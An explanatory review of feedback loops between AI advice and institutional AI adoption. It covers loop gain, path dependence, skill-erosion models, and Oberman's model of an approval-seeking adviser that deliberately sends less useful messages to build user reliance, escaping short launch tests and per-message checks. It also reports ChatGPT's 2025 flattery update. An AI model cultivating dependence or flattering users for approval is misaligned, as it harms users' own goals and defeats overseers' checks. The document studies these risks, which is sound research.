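# Feedback loops between AI advice and human decisions about AI

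## What the feedback loop is and how it could grow

People in companies and governments now ask questions of language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of those questions are about AI itself, such as whether to buy it, which tasks to give it, and how closely to check its work. If the answers make adoption more likely, and adoption leads to AI influencing more decisions, the result is a feedback loop, in which an effect influences its own cause. An institution could then use AI more for reasons other than how well AI does the work, and the institution's goals could shift along the way. Researchers have studied parts of this process, mostly in isolation, but no known study traces the whole loop in one institution.

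A hypothetical example shows how the parts would fit together. The head of claims at a home insurer asks a language model whether software should do the initial sorting of water-damage claims, which six clerks do by hand. The reply weighs costs against savings and recommends the software, and she buys it. A year later, four of the clerks have left, customers file claims through a form built for the software, and the company employs an automation manager with a budget. That manager goes back to the language model and asks whether software should also decide the payouts.

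The story contains four links:

1. AI advice leans towards AI. A model has a pro-AI bias when it rates AI options higher than matched alternatives or recorded outcomes justify. If the software really was the better choice, the reply was simply good advice.
2. People follow the advice. The head of claims could have ignored it, or asked the clerks.
3. Adoption changes what the institution wants or can do. The insurer has lost most of the people who could sort claims by hand, and it has gained a manager whose job is automation.
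4. The changed institution brings AI into more decisions, and some of those begin with a new request for AI advice.

Delegation and reliance also belong with link 2. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system. Reliance is the tendency to follow or use AI, built up over repeated use. Merely asking an AI a question counts as neither. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) say delegation begins when someone uses an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or less thought of their own. They note that most existing studies measure willingness or self-reported use, so the evidence for delegation in this strong sense is uneven.

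### Reinforcing and balancing loops

Martin (1997) uses the example of a cold room to explain feedback loops in *An Introduction to Feedback*, an MIT teaching text. Putting on a sweater doesn't change the room's temperature, so it doesn't create a loop. A thermostat that turns on the furnace does change the temperature, which then determines whether the furnace stays on. This is a balancing loop, in which a change produces a response that counters it. In a reinforcing loop, a change produces more change in the same direction. For example, 100 bacteria that double every half hour become 25,600 in four hours. The older names for these loops are negative and positive feedback, respectively, though Martin notes that "positive" does not mean good.

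The insurer's four links form a reinforcing loop, but balancing loops would also act on it. For example, if the software rejects valid claims, complaints rise and managers may bring clerks back. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, combines a loop of each type in one mathematical model. In the model, people who rely on AI lose skill, which makes AI more attractive by comparison, but AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce it. The outcome depends on the relative strength of the two loops, so finding a reinforcing loop in an organisation is not enough to predict how much it will eventually use AI.

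### What an institution prefers

Institutions have no minds, so "institutional preference" here means what an organisation tends to choose, as shown in its budgets, rules, defaults, hiring and purchases. It can differ from the preference of any one member, and even from that of most members. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List distinguishes a summary of members' opinions, such as a poll result, from corporate attitudes, which are the attitudes an organised group acts on.

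His example of three people whose majority opinions contradict each other fits the insurer's board. Suppose the company's rule is to automate payouts if the software is accurate and staff can still catch its errors. One director believes both, another believes only that the software is accurate, and the third believes only that staff can catch the errors. Each condition gets two votes out of three, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will automate payouts, although two directors think the company should not. AI advice might only have to change one director's mind about one condition to change the company's choice.

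Outsiders can observe such a preference in what the organisation does. *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, a management research paper, defines a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which lets researchers compare the strategy managers intended with the one they carried out. One of its case studies covers Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974. At the insurer, the equivalent would be several years of records on whom it hired, which option its purchasing forms listed first, and whether a manager had to give a written reason for using a person instead of software. But an insurer that has lost its clerks will choose software again and again, and that pattern alone cannot show whether it prefers software or has no other way to get the work done.

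### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence means that where a process ends depends on early steps, even small ones. The economist Paul David made the idea famous with the history of the typewriter keyboard. As David (1985) tells it in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the layout came from attempts to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Teachers of touch typing then adapted their new method to that keyboard. Employers had a reason to buy the machines typists knew, which in turn gave typists a reason to learn QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on the layout, just as better engineering was removing the jamming problem that had led to it.

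David compares this with drawing balls from an urn. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so that colour is more likely to be drawn again. In a stronger version, one colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, and nobody can tell at the start which one.

Lock-in is a state that has become too hard to leave even if a better one exists. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes how a single organisation gets there. Its choices are open at first, then self-reinforcing processes narrow them until it is locked in. One such process is coordination. The more departments of the insurer work with the software's claim format, the more easily they deal with one another, and the harder it becomes for any one department to do things differently. Money already spent does not count as path dependence on this account, because it doesn't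 make leaving harder over time. Sydow and colleagues also treat lock-in inside an organisation as a matter of degree. A chief executive can order a change, which nobody could do for the typewriter market, though such orders often fail.

### Loop gain

How much adoption grows depends on the loop gain, g, which is the amount of further adoption that one unit of adoption causes in the next round. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured this gain in a real institution.

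Suppose some outside event raises the share of the insurer's decisions that involve AI by 10 percentage points. In the next round that rise causes a further 10g points, then 10g², and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10/(1 − g).

If g is the product of the strengths of four links, it is about 0.41 when each strength is 0.8 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 0.89 when each is 0.97.

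| Loop gain | Initial rise | Next round | Round after that | Final rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (four links of 0.8) | 10 | 4.1 | 1.7 | about 17 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.89 (four links of 0.97) | 10 | 8.9 | 7.8 | about 87 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 100 |

*All rises in percentage points.*

At a gain of 0.9, the ceiling stops the process, because no company can use AI in more than 100 per cent of its decisions. A company that already used some AI would reach the ceiling sooner. At a gain of exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points, and above 1 the rounds get larger, so in both cases growth continues until it reaches the ceiling or the gain changes. Growth can still be slow. With a gain of 0.9, covering half the distance to the ceiling takes about seven rounds, or seven years if each round is an annual budget.

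A reinforcing loop with a gain below 1 settles down, which may sound like a contradiction. Richardson's *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity* discusses an example from economics, the consumption multiplier. Government spending raises incomes, and people spend part of the extra income, which becomes income for others. Because they spend only part of it, each round is smaller than the last and total income levels off. Richardson treats the multiplier as a reinforcing loop joined to a balancing loop that always dominates it.

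He also shows that multiplying the links makes sense because the effect of a change that travels round a loop is the product of its effects at each step. If all four links are at 0.97 and something halves one of them, the gain falls to about 0.44 and the final rise drops from 87 points to 18. If any link is zero, the gain is zero and the rise stays at the initial 10 points. The strength of a single link depends on the units used to measure advice or preference, but the gain does not, because those units cancel in the product.

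All this assumes that effects are linear, meaning that the next unit of adoption has the same effect at 80 per cent adoption as at 10 per cent, and that nothing outside the loop changes. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. A company will probably automate its easiest tasks first, which would lower the gain as adoption rises. In the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling, Richardson finds that the balancing loop takes over at half the maximum. The gain could also rise for a while, for instance when the last person who knows the manual procedure retires. A zero in link 2 breaks only the loop that runs through advice. In Lambiotte's model, lost skill drives adoption without anyone asking an AI system for advice.

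The loop's gain also depends on which organisations are counted as part of it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a different loop, the use of AI in research that produces better AI, and finds a similar threshold at 1. In his model, a group of organisations can pass the threshold together while each stays below it alone, because gains spread between them. As an invented example, suppose two insurers each have an internal gain of 0.6. If each also passes on 0.5 of its own rise to the other, the pair has a combined gain of 1.1, which is above the threshold.

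### Other reasons why adoption rises

If AI's share of decisions at the insurer rose from 10 to 60 per cent in three years, the loop would be only one possible cause. The software may have improved until it sorted claims better than the clerks, or its price may have dropped. A competitor may have cut its premiums after automating, and the parent company may have responded by setting a target for AI use. Any of these would have increased adoption even if nobody had asked a language model for advice.

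Growth alone does not show that a loop exists. An outside push of 50 points with no loop produces a rise of 50 points, and so does a push of 10 points with a gain of 0.8. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Heavy spending can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may amplify too slowly for anyone to notice.

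Outside causes and loops can also work together. In Lambiotte's model, a period of low prices can leave a population dependent on AI even after prices go back up, because people have lost the skill to work without it. Someone who looked only at the years of rising adoption would correctly attribute the rise to low prices but miss the loss of skill that kept adoption high afterwards. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, a related 2026 modelling paper, recommends measuring how persistent people's choices to use AI are and how much unaided skill they keep, in addition to adoption rates and average performance.

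A loop need not be harmful. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. If the insurer's software pays valid claims faster and with fewer errors, a loop that spreads it helps customers. Economists and organisation theorists disagree on whether the concept of path dependence should include harm. David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, holds that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Sydow and colleagues include potential inefficiency in their definition because, they argue, an organisation that cannot change course will eventually need to. Both views can be right about the insurer. Its software may be a good choice today, but the insurer risks being stuck with it if it gets worse or something better comes along.

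### Which evidence bears on which link

Mathematical models can cover all four links at once and show under what conditions adoption would settle, run to a limit or become hard to reverse. Modelers choose the links and their strengths, so a model cannot establish that any real insurer meets those conditions. Arguments about institutions mostly concern links 3 and 4. They describe mechanisms, such as competition between firms, but rarely include estimates of how large the effects are. Some extend to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions.

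Researchers can study link 1 by giving a language model the same decision many times, with an AI option and a matched human option, and counting how often it recommends each. This does not measure whether a head of claims would act on the recommendation.

The best evidence for link 2 comes from experiments on people. In the negotiation experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants who had asked for AI help often changed its suggestions or ignored them, so a bias in the advice may only partly carry over to the decision. Since participants chose when to use the AI, differences between users and non-users partly reflect the kinds of people in each group. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning some research papers to receive AI feedback, then examined their authors' later manuscripts. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little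 sign of language models, the study's measure of later use was 0.150 with the feedback and 0.142 without it. The difference is small, but it is evidence that receiving AI advice leads people to use more AI, an effect few experiments test. The feedback was about the papers, not about whether to use AI, so contact with AI may increase its use even when the advice doesn't favor it.

Researchers can use records from deployed systems to follow links 2 and 4 for months, in real work and on a larger scale than any laboratory allows, but these records seldom show why use rose. Surveys and documented cases, such as that of a minister who asked a chatbot about AI adoption, provide evidence about motives, rules and budgets, and therefore about links 3 and 4, though people do not always know or report what influenced them.

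Tracking the whole loop would take data on every round. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for recommender systems, the software that suggests videos, products or routes. Users' choices become training data for these systems, which then shape the users' next choices. According to the paper, existing datasets typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand. For the insurer, the missing record would be a dated series containing each question to the language model, the reply, the decision that followed, its effects on staffing and budgets, and the next question.

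## A model in which advice increases its own influence

In August 2026 Adam Oberman, of McGill University, published a mathematical model in which a person becomes less free to ignore an AI adviser as they use it. The freedom to ignore advice is why an adviser that can only talk may seem safe. The model follows one person and one adviser through a series of rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts, sometimes on the advice and sometimes on their own judgement. The adviser's influence is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and its messages can raise that share.

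The model therefore concerns how link 2 of the loop, in which people follow advice, could strengthen over time. It does not address whether the advice favours AI.

### How reliance builds and fades

Oberman describes the change in influence from one round to the next with a single rule:

e(next) = (1 − d)e + h(1 − e)

- e is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. At 0 the person ignores every message, and at 1 they follow every message.
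- h is the reliance that a message builds, as a fraction of the behaviour that does not yet follow the advice.
- d is decay, the fraction of existing reliance that fades in each round.

Suppose h is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. A person who follows the advice 20 per cent of the time will follow it 20.8 per cent of the time after one reliance-building message. At 80 per cent, the same message adds only 0.2 points because there is less room for an increase. A message can build reliance even if it recommends what the person was already going to do, so checking whether each piece of advice changed a decision would not reveal the build-up.

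If every message builds reliance at the same rate, influence settles where gains and losses are equal. Setting e(next) equal to e gives d × e = h(1 − e), and so

e = h/(h + d).

When h and d are both 0.01, influence settles at 50 per cent. If d is 0.001 instead, it settles at about 91 per cent. Starting from zero, influence gets halfway to the first level in about 34 rounds and halfway to the second in about 63. Small differences in how quickly people fall out of the habit therefore have a large effect on long-run influence.

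Under this rule, advice increases its own influence, but at a slowing rate. Two people who start at 10 and 60 per cent move closer together if they get the same messages, and there is no tipping point between them. The rule on its own is therefore a balancing loop, in the terms of the previous section. A reinforcing loop would need something extra, for example a person who asks more questions the more they rely on the answers.

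### When building reliance pays

An adviser's reward determines whether it would keep sending messages that build reliance. Oberman assumes that this reward is the user's approval, which has two parts. One depends on the content of the message, and the other equals a × e, where a is the extra approval that comes with full reliance. The reasoning for the second part is that people who already defer to an adviser question the same answer less and rate it higher.

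In each round the adviser can send the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a message that is engaging but slightly less useful. The engaging message lowers approval by c now and raises it later. The adviser's choice depends on its patience, p, the weight its reward gives to the next round relative to the current one. When p is 0.95, approval ten rounds away counts for about 60 per cent as much as approval now.

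One reliance-building message raises the next round's influence by h(1 − e), which is worth a × h(1 − e) in approval. The benefit continues in later rounds, shrinking with decay and with impatience. Adding up all the later rounds gives

p × a × h(1 − e) / (1 − p(1 − d)),

and the message pays if this total is greater than c. For a person who starts with no reliance, that happens when patience is above

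c / (a × h + c(1 − d)).

Each further message has less behaviour left to win over, so the benefit falls as influence rises. Building reliance stops paying at

e = 1 − c(1 − p(1 − d)) / (a × h × p).

This stopping point is exact when there is no decay. With decay, the true stopping point is lower in every case Oberman computed.

His main example sets a at 1, c at 0.1, h at 0.01 and d at 0, which makes the patience threshold 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At a patience of 0.95, the adviser loses 0.1 by sending the first reliance-building message but gains 0.19 over time, so the message is worth sending. After 64 rounds, influence has reached about 0.47 and the gain from another such message has dropped to 0.1, so the adviser switches permanently to helpful answers. Influence then stays constant because nothing in this example makes it fade.

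| Patience | Return on the first message (cost 0.1) | Influence at which building stops | Rounds of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.99 | 459 |

*Calculated from Oberman's formulas with a = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and d = 0.*

An adviser with an unchanged preference for approval can therefore behave faultlessly in short relationships and build dependence in long ones. A test that covers only short conversations would miss its tendency to build dependence.

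The threshold also depends on how quickly messages build reliance and on decay. If each message builds reliance ten times faster (h = 0.1), the threshold drops to 0.5, and an adviser with a patience of 0.55 builds reliance for two rounds before it stops. In the main example, a decay of 0.05 raises the threshold to about 0.952, just enough to keep the adviser with a patience of 0.95 from building reliance. With decay of 0.1 or more, an adviser doesn't gain from building reliance at any patience below 1. When an adviser does gain despite decay, it may never stop building reliance. In one case that Oberman computed, it never does, and its influence settles at two thirds.

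### What limits the loss

The main example also has a simple measure of harm. In each round the person chooses between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy alternative, worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard task. The adviser's messages push them towards the easy one, so at influence e they can count on only 1 − e per round. When e is 0.47, they lose almost half of what they could secure alone.

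This is a worst-case measure. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would do no damage, however much influence it had. Oberman still counts the person as less secure, because they would be unable to resist if the advice changed.

A check at launch offers little protection. The person in the example starts with an influence of zero and would pass any test of over-reliance, yet influence reaches 0.47 after 64 rounds, and an adviser rewarded over a longer period would take it close to 1. Oberman proves that the starting level puts no limit on later loss unless that period is also known. Checking messages one at a time fails as well. No message can shift behaviour by more than the current level of influence, so every message passes a test that uses that level as its standard.

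A partial real-world parallel occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, although the tests before launch had mostly looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had no launch test for flattery, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The episode shows that launch tests can miss a problem, but it is not evidence that a model's influence grows after launch, because the flattery was there from the start.

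An outside cap, one that the conversation cannot change, works better in the model. If it keeps e at or below 0.1, the person in the example loses at most 10 per cent of the value per round from then on. But a patient adviser still gains from building reliance as long as there is room below the cap.

A short memory has the opposite strengths. If the person's reliance resets to zero at regular intervals, a reliance-building message can produce gains only until the end of the session. In the example with a patience of 0.95, the first message of a 15-round session gains about 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. In a 16-round session it gains about 0.102, so building reliance becomes worthwhile.

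The switch at 16 rounds is sharp, but its immediate effect is small. In a 16-round session, only the first message is worth sending, and influence reaches 1 per cent. By the same calculation, in a 50-round session the adviser builds influence for 27 rounds, and it reaches about 24 per cent. The reset works by removing the incentive to build influence and does not directly limit influence within a session. Influence can still be high if people return to each session already trusting the adviser, or if a single session builds reliance quickly.

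Neither measure undoes what has already happened. Oberman shows this with a person who is in a good situation and will stay there unless advice moves them to a bad one that they cannot leave. If influence is capped at 0.1 and the adviser always recommends the move, the chance of still being in the good situation is 0.9 after one round and about 0.12 after twenty. Resets don't prevent this either, because resetting the person's reliance on advice doesn't return them to the good situation. Similarly, if the home insurer from the previous section limited its use of AI advice after its clerks had left, the limit would not bring them back.

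A cap also limits good advice, and a reset discards memory that may be useful. Oberman nevertheless argues for installing both at the start, before anyone knows whether they are needed, because neither can recover earlier losses.

### How well the assumptions hold

#### One number for reliance

Oberman calls the single number a caricature, since people trust an adviser on some subjects and not others. Other research supports that criticism. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews studies of repeated AI use and concludes that models should let reliance vary over time and between people. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) lists over-reliance, loss of skill and drift in people's values as separate long-run effects.

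Different aspects of reliance can also move in different directions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to talk to warmer or colder versions of a language model every weekday for four weeks. Over the month, participants became sadder about ending the conversations but felt less understood by the AI. A single measure of reliance would either average these changes or leave one out.

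The simplification is probably acceptable for showing that influence can grow, but it is less suitable for setting a cap. An insurer where AI advice has an average influence of 10 per cent might follow that advice on every software purchase and on nothing else.

#### Reliance and approval

The model depends on the extra approval from reliance, a, because without it the adviser would have no reason to accept a loss now. The evidence on whether reliance increases approval is mixed.

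*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions in which users might have been handing over their judgement or adopting false beliefs got a higher than average share of thumbs up. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words, or adopted its value judgements, and often regretted it. Users may therefore approve of the chatbot more as they defer to it more, until something goes visibly wrong. The ratings don't show which causes the other, since people who were pleased with the chatbot for other reasons may also have deferred to it more.

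Kirk and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence about causation, but its results fit the model less well. The warmer versions of the AI raised reliance by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. People at first found them 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. If reliance made people rate the AI more generously, the difference should have held or grown. The experiment does not measure a directly, because it compared different versions of the AI and did not ask more and less reliant people to rate the same answer.

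Oberman also assumes that building reliance lowers approval at first, by an amount c. The 11-point advantage at the start casts doubt on this assumption, because the versions that built more reliance were more appealing from the first conversation, and people found them about equally helpful. If c is zero, the patience threshold is also zero, provided that reliance brings any later approval. If c is negative, building reliance raises approval immediately. A short memory would then be a poor safeguard, because the adviser would not need later rounds to make up for an initial loss. This possibility seems more serious than the patient strategy in Oberman's example, since it requires no planning.

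#### An adviser that looks ahead

The model's adviser seeks the greatest total approval over the whole relationship, whereas companies train language models on a mixture of goals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things it considers. It also says that the 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and that this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Approval is therefore one part of the reward, and its weight can change between updates.

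Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the software that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite users to hand over their judgement. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change the share that encouraged users to do so. At least for that model, the scores did not reflect users' apparent preference for deferring.

Oberman links patience, meaning how much weight the reward gives to later approval, to an assistant's memory and the length of the relationship. But an assistant with a long memory need not have a patient reward. If its training scored each reply separately, the reward did not include later approval, however long people go on using the assistant. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that current training favours whatever feels supportive in the moment, and that companies'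 pricing and retention goals add to the pressure to keep users engaged.

Companies can lengthen that horizon. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In Oberman's model, greater patience makes building reliance worthwhile. Whether OpenAI's change would have that effect in practice depends on how the company measures satisfaction. A survey that picks up later regret would count against harmful reliance, whereas a measure of continued use would reward it.

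Rewards for continued use already exist in other kinds of software. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest that chooses what to show users partly by its expected effect on later engagement. It improved measures of engagement and retention in experiments on live users. The system recommends images rather than advising on business decisions, but it shows that a long-horizon reward is technically feasible.

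#### No learning from bad advice

In Oberman's rule, reliance changes according to how strongly a message builds it, regardless of whether the advice was right. He chose this to find limits that hold regardless of how good the advice is. Whether the rule describes people depends on whether they find out the right answer.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In one experiment, the adviser was a language model that argued either for the correct answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the person had given with confidence. When people had seen the right answer after each discussion, the model persuaded 67 per cent of them on the fifth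 question if it had previously argued for correct answers, and 21 per cent if it had argued for wrong ones. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model's assumption is therefore wrong for people who get quick feedback and fairly accurate for people who get none. People taking advice on adopting AI are closer to the second group. The insurer might learn after a year whether its software paid off, and even then a mild winter or a change in prices could explain the result.

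The same research suggests that people may rely heavily on an adviser from the start. In another experiment, language models won 83 per cent of first disagreements, before people had any record to judge them by. After four correct answers they won 90 per cent, but the main test could not distinguish this increase from no change. A follow-up comparison that allowed for how often the adviser was right found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent. Winning an argument about a physics puzzle differs from directing someone's behaviour, and the researchers had told the models to be persuasive. But if reliance starts high, Oberman's adviser has little to gain from building more. At a patience of 0.95, it would stop building reliance at 0.47, so anyone who began above that level would get only helpful answers. The main concern would then be whether reliance falls when it should.

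#### Wants that stay the same

Oberman measures loss against the person's initial goals and leaves out changes in them. A person whose goals had shifted towards the adviser's recommendations might see no loss. Kirk and colleagues found that people who had used the warmer versions became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, even as they found the conversations less appealing, which hints at such a change. The omission matters more for an institution, because a change in its preferences is part of link 3.

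### From one person to an institution

The model could describe the insurer only if e were redefined as the share of the insurer's decisions that follow AI advice. That share would combine the decisions of many people, who may use different AI systems and have different amounts of authority. A claims clerk's reliance on AI would matter less than that of the person who writes the purchasing rules.

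The model would also need a new definition of a round's length. Sixty-four chat messages might take an employee a week, but 64 annual budgets would take longer than most careers. If influence grows through daily use and affects yearly decisions, the model needs both time scales.

In a workplace, approval would not come only from the person in the conversation. An employee may give an answer a thumbs up, while a manager who never saw it decides whether to renew the contract. The two could reward different behaviour. The model also includes only one adviser, and a supplier that could lose the contract to a competitor might have different incentives from that adviser.

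Resets would be weaker, because deleting a chatbot's memory does not delete a person's habits, let alone a company's. Even flattery does not disappear entirely. *PersistBench* (2026) found that removing stored memories reduced it substantially in five language models but left a failure rate of about 30 per cent. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI access to past chats made no difference to how people rated it. The insurer could still rely on the chatbot after a reset if it had designed a form for the software or required managers to consult it first.

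The model would also need to specify whether the advice favours AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 10 of 100 decisions the language model recommends software where the insurer would have chosen people. If the insurer follows the advice 10 per cent of the time, one decision changes, and at an influence of 0.47 between four and five do. If the advice did not lean towards AI, growing influence would not by itself shift the choice between people and software. A feedback loop would also require the extra adoptions of software to lead to more questions or stronger reliance, and Oberman's rule contains no such effect.

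Oberman raises a further problem with a cap. His guarantee depends on a cap that the interaction cannot change, but the people who set an institution's caps also use AI. The insurer might decide that AI advice can settle no more than one purchase in ten. If the committee that reviews this cap each year asks a language model whether it is still sensible, AI advice can influence the cap. Oberman therefore claims his guarantee only for a single relationship between a person and an adviser.

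The model holds people's skills constant, but people can lose skills through disuse, and neither a cap nor a reset restores them. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) shows that such losses can make early differences in reliance last, even when the AI has no incentive to encourage reliance.

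## A model in which delegation erodes the skill to work without AI

A clerk who hands most insurance claims to software gets less practice at judging claims. If the clerk's own decisions then get worse, handing over the remaining claims looks sensible. Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi model this loop mathematically in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Their model covers links 3 and 4 for a single person, who loses an ability by using AI and then uses AI more. The loop doesn't require advice about AI or a company that profits from dependence.

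### The two equations

The model follows a person who does many similar tasks and delegates some of them to AI. Two quantities change over time:

- s is the person's skill at working without AI, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.
- x is delegation, the share of tasks the person hands to AI.

Three other quantities stay fixed. A is the AI's skill on the same scale, D is how strongly unused skill decays, and k is how quickly people adjust how much they delegate.

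rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − x)(1 − s) − D × x × s]

rate of change of x = k × x(1 − x) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

The bracket in the first equation subtracts decay from practice. Practice adds more skill when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. Decay removes more skill when the AI does more of the tasks and the person has more to lose. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

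The second equation compares the quality of the AI's work with the person's. Huang and Vishnoi measure quality by loss, the squared distance from perfection, so a skill of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Delegation rises when the AI's loss is smaller than the person's and falls when it is larger. The person considers only current results and ignores the practice they are missing.

### Fixed and adaptive delegation

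Suppose a manager fixes the share of tasks that go to AI. Only the first equation then matters, and skill settles at

(1 − x)/(1 − x + D × x)

wherever it started. With a decay strength of 2, skill settles at 0.60 if the person delegates 25 per cent of tasks and at 0.43 if they delegate 40 per cent. More delegation means less skill, but the difference is moderate and a new rule would reverse it.

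If people choose how much to delegate by comparing results, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person has perfect skill and delegates nothing, and in the other, they have no skill and delegate everything. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin, and Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the two basins.

That curve contains a saddle point, named after the shape of a mountain pass. A ball placed exactly at the top of a pass stays there, but a slight push sends it down into one valley or the other. With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the saddle point is where the person's skill is 0.5 and delegation is 0.33. The person and the AI do equally good work there, so the person has no reason to change how much they delegate. Practice and decay also cancel out when the person delegates a third of the tasks.

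Two people who start with a skill of 0.5, on either side of that point, end up far apart:

| Time | Skill, starting at 25% delegation | Delegation | Skill, starting at 40% delegation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.46 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 12% | 0.36 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.18 | 96% |

*Calculated from the equations with A = 0.5, D = 2 and k = 3. The time units are arbitrary.*

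The person who starts at 25 per cent gets enough practice to become slightly better than the AI, so they delegate less and practise more. The person who starts at 40 per cent loses skill faster than practice restores it. The AI's work begins to look better than their own, and they delegate more. The outcome is path-dependent, since the starting point determines whether delegation falls or rises. Oberman's rule for reliance, which holds skill constant, has no such boundary between starting points.

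### Why better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely

Raising the AI's skill to 0.8 moves the saddle to a skill of 0.8 and delegation of 11 per cent. A person must now be much better before their own work beats the AI's, and until then they keep delegating more. The boundary never falls as skill rises, so at a skill of 0.5 it is at most 11 per cent. The person in the table who started at 25 per cent and recovered would therefore now lose their skill.

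Huang and Vishnoi prove in general that a more skilled AI never shrinks the low-skill basin. As the AI approaches perfection, the basin expands to include everyone who delegates at all. If the AI improves while people are using it, the basin's boundary can move past someone who started outside it.

Delegation in the model depends on how good people believe the AI is. In a variant where people can misjudge the AI, overestimating it enlarges the low-skill basin just as a real improvement would. If the AI's true skill is 0.5 but people believe it is 0.8, the basin's boundary runs through 11 per cent delegation instead of 33, and people who cross it end up relying on an AI half as good as a perfect worker. Advice that favours AI could lead people to overestimate it, which would connect link 1 to the loss of skill.

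### Early gains and later losses

Delegation can improve results at first. A person with a skill of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 when working alone, but an average loss of about 0.33 when delegating 30 per cent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. But they would have kept learning if they had worked alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse with it than they would have without it. The advantage ends, at the latest, when they would have matched the AI's skill by working alone.

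| AI skill | Delegation at the saddle | Time for an unaided learner to catch up from 0.4 | Final loss under full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10.9 | 0.01 |

*Calculated from the equations with D = 2.*

The gains could last about 15 times as long with an AI skill of 0.9 as with one of 0.5. A trial of a few months might therefore correctly measure an improvement but give no evidence about the eventual result.

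Repeatedly comparing users' performance with and without AI wouldn't help either, because the benefit of AI can appear to grow while the work gets worse. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, so the apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15. A fair comparison needs people who never had the AI, because testing users without it doesn't show how much they would have learned on their own.

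### How much is lost

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the argument. The long-run loss is measured against an unaided learner who reaches perfect skill, so it equals (1 − A)². This loss is serious for a mediocre AI and close to zero for a very good one. Better AI therefore makes the low-skill outcome more likely but less harmful, at least to the quality of everyday work.

The model also assumes that people can reach perfect skill, which is generous. If human skill at some task could not exceed 0.7 and the AI's skill was 0.9, the lowest possible loss would be 0.09 without AI and 0.01 with full delegation. Nobody's own work would ever beat the AI's, so delegation would rise from every starting point toward a single stable outcome. For tasks in which AI outperforms experts, a model with one stable outcome seems more accurate than one with two basins.

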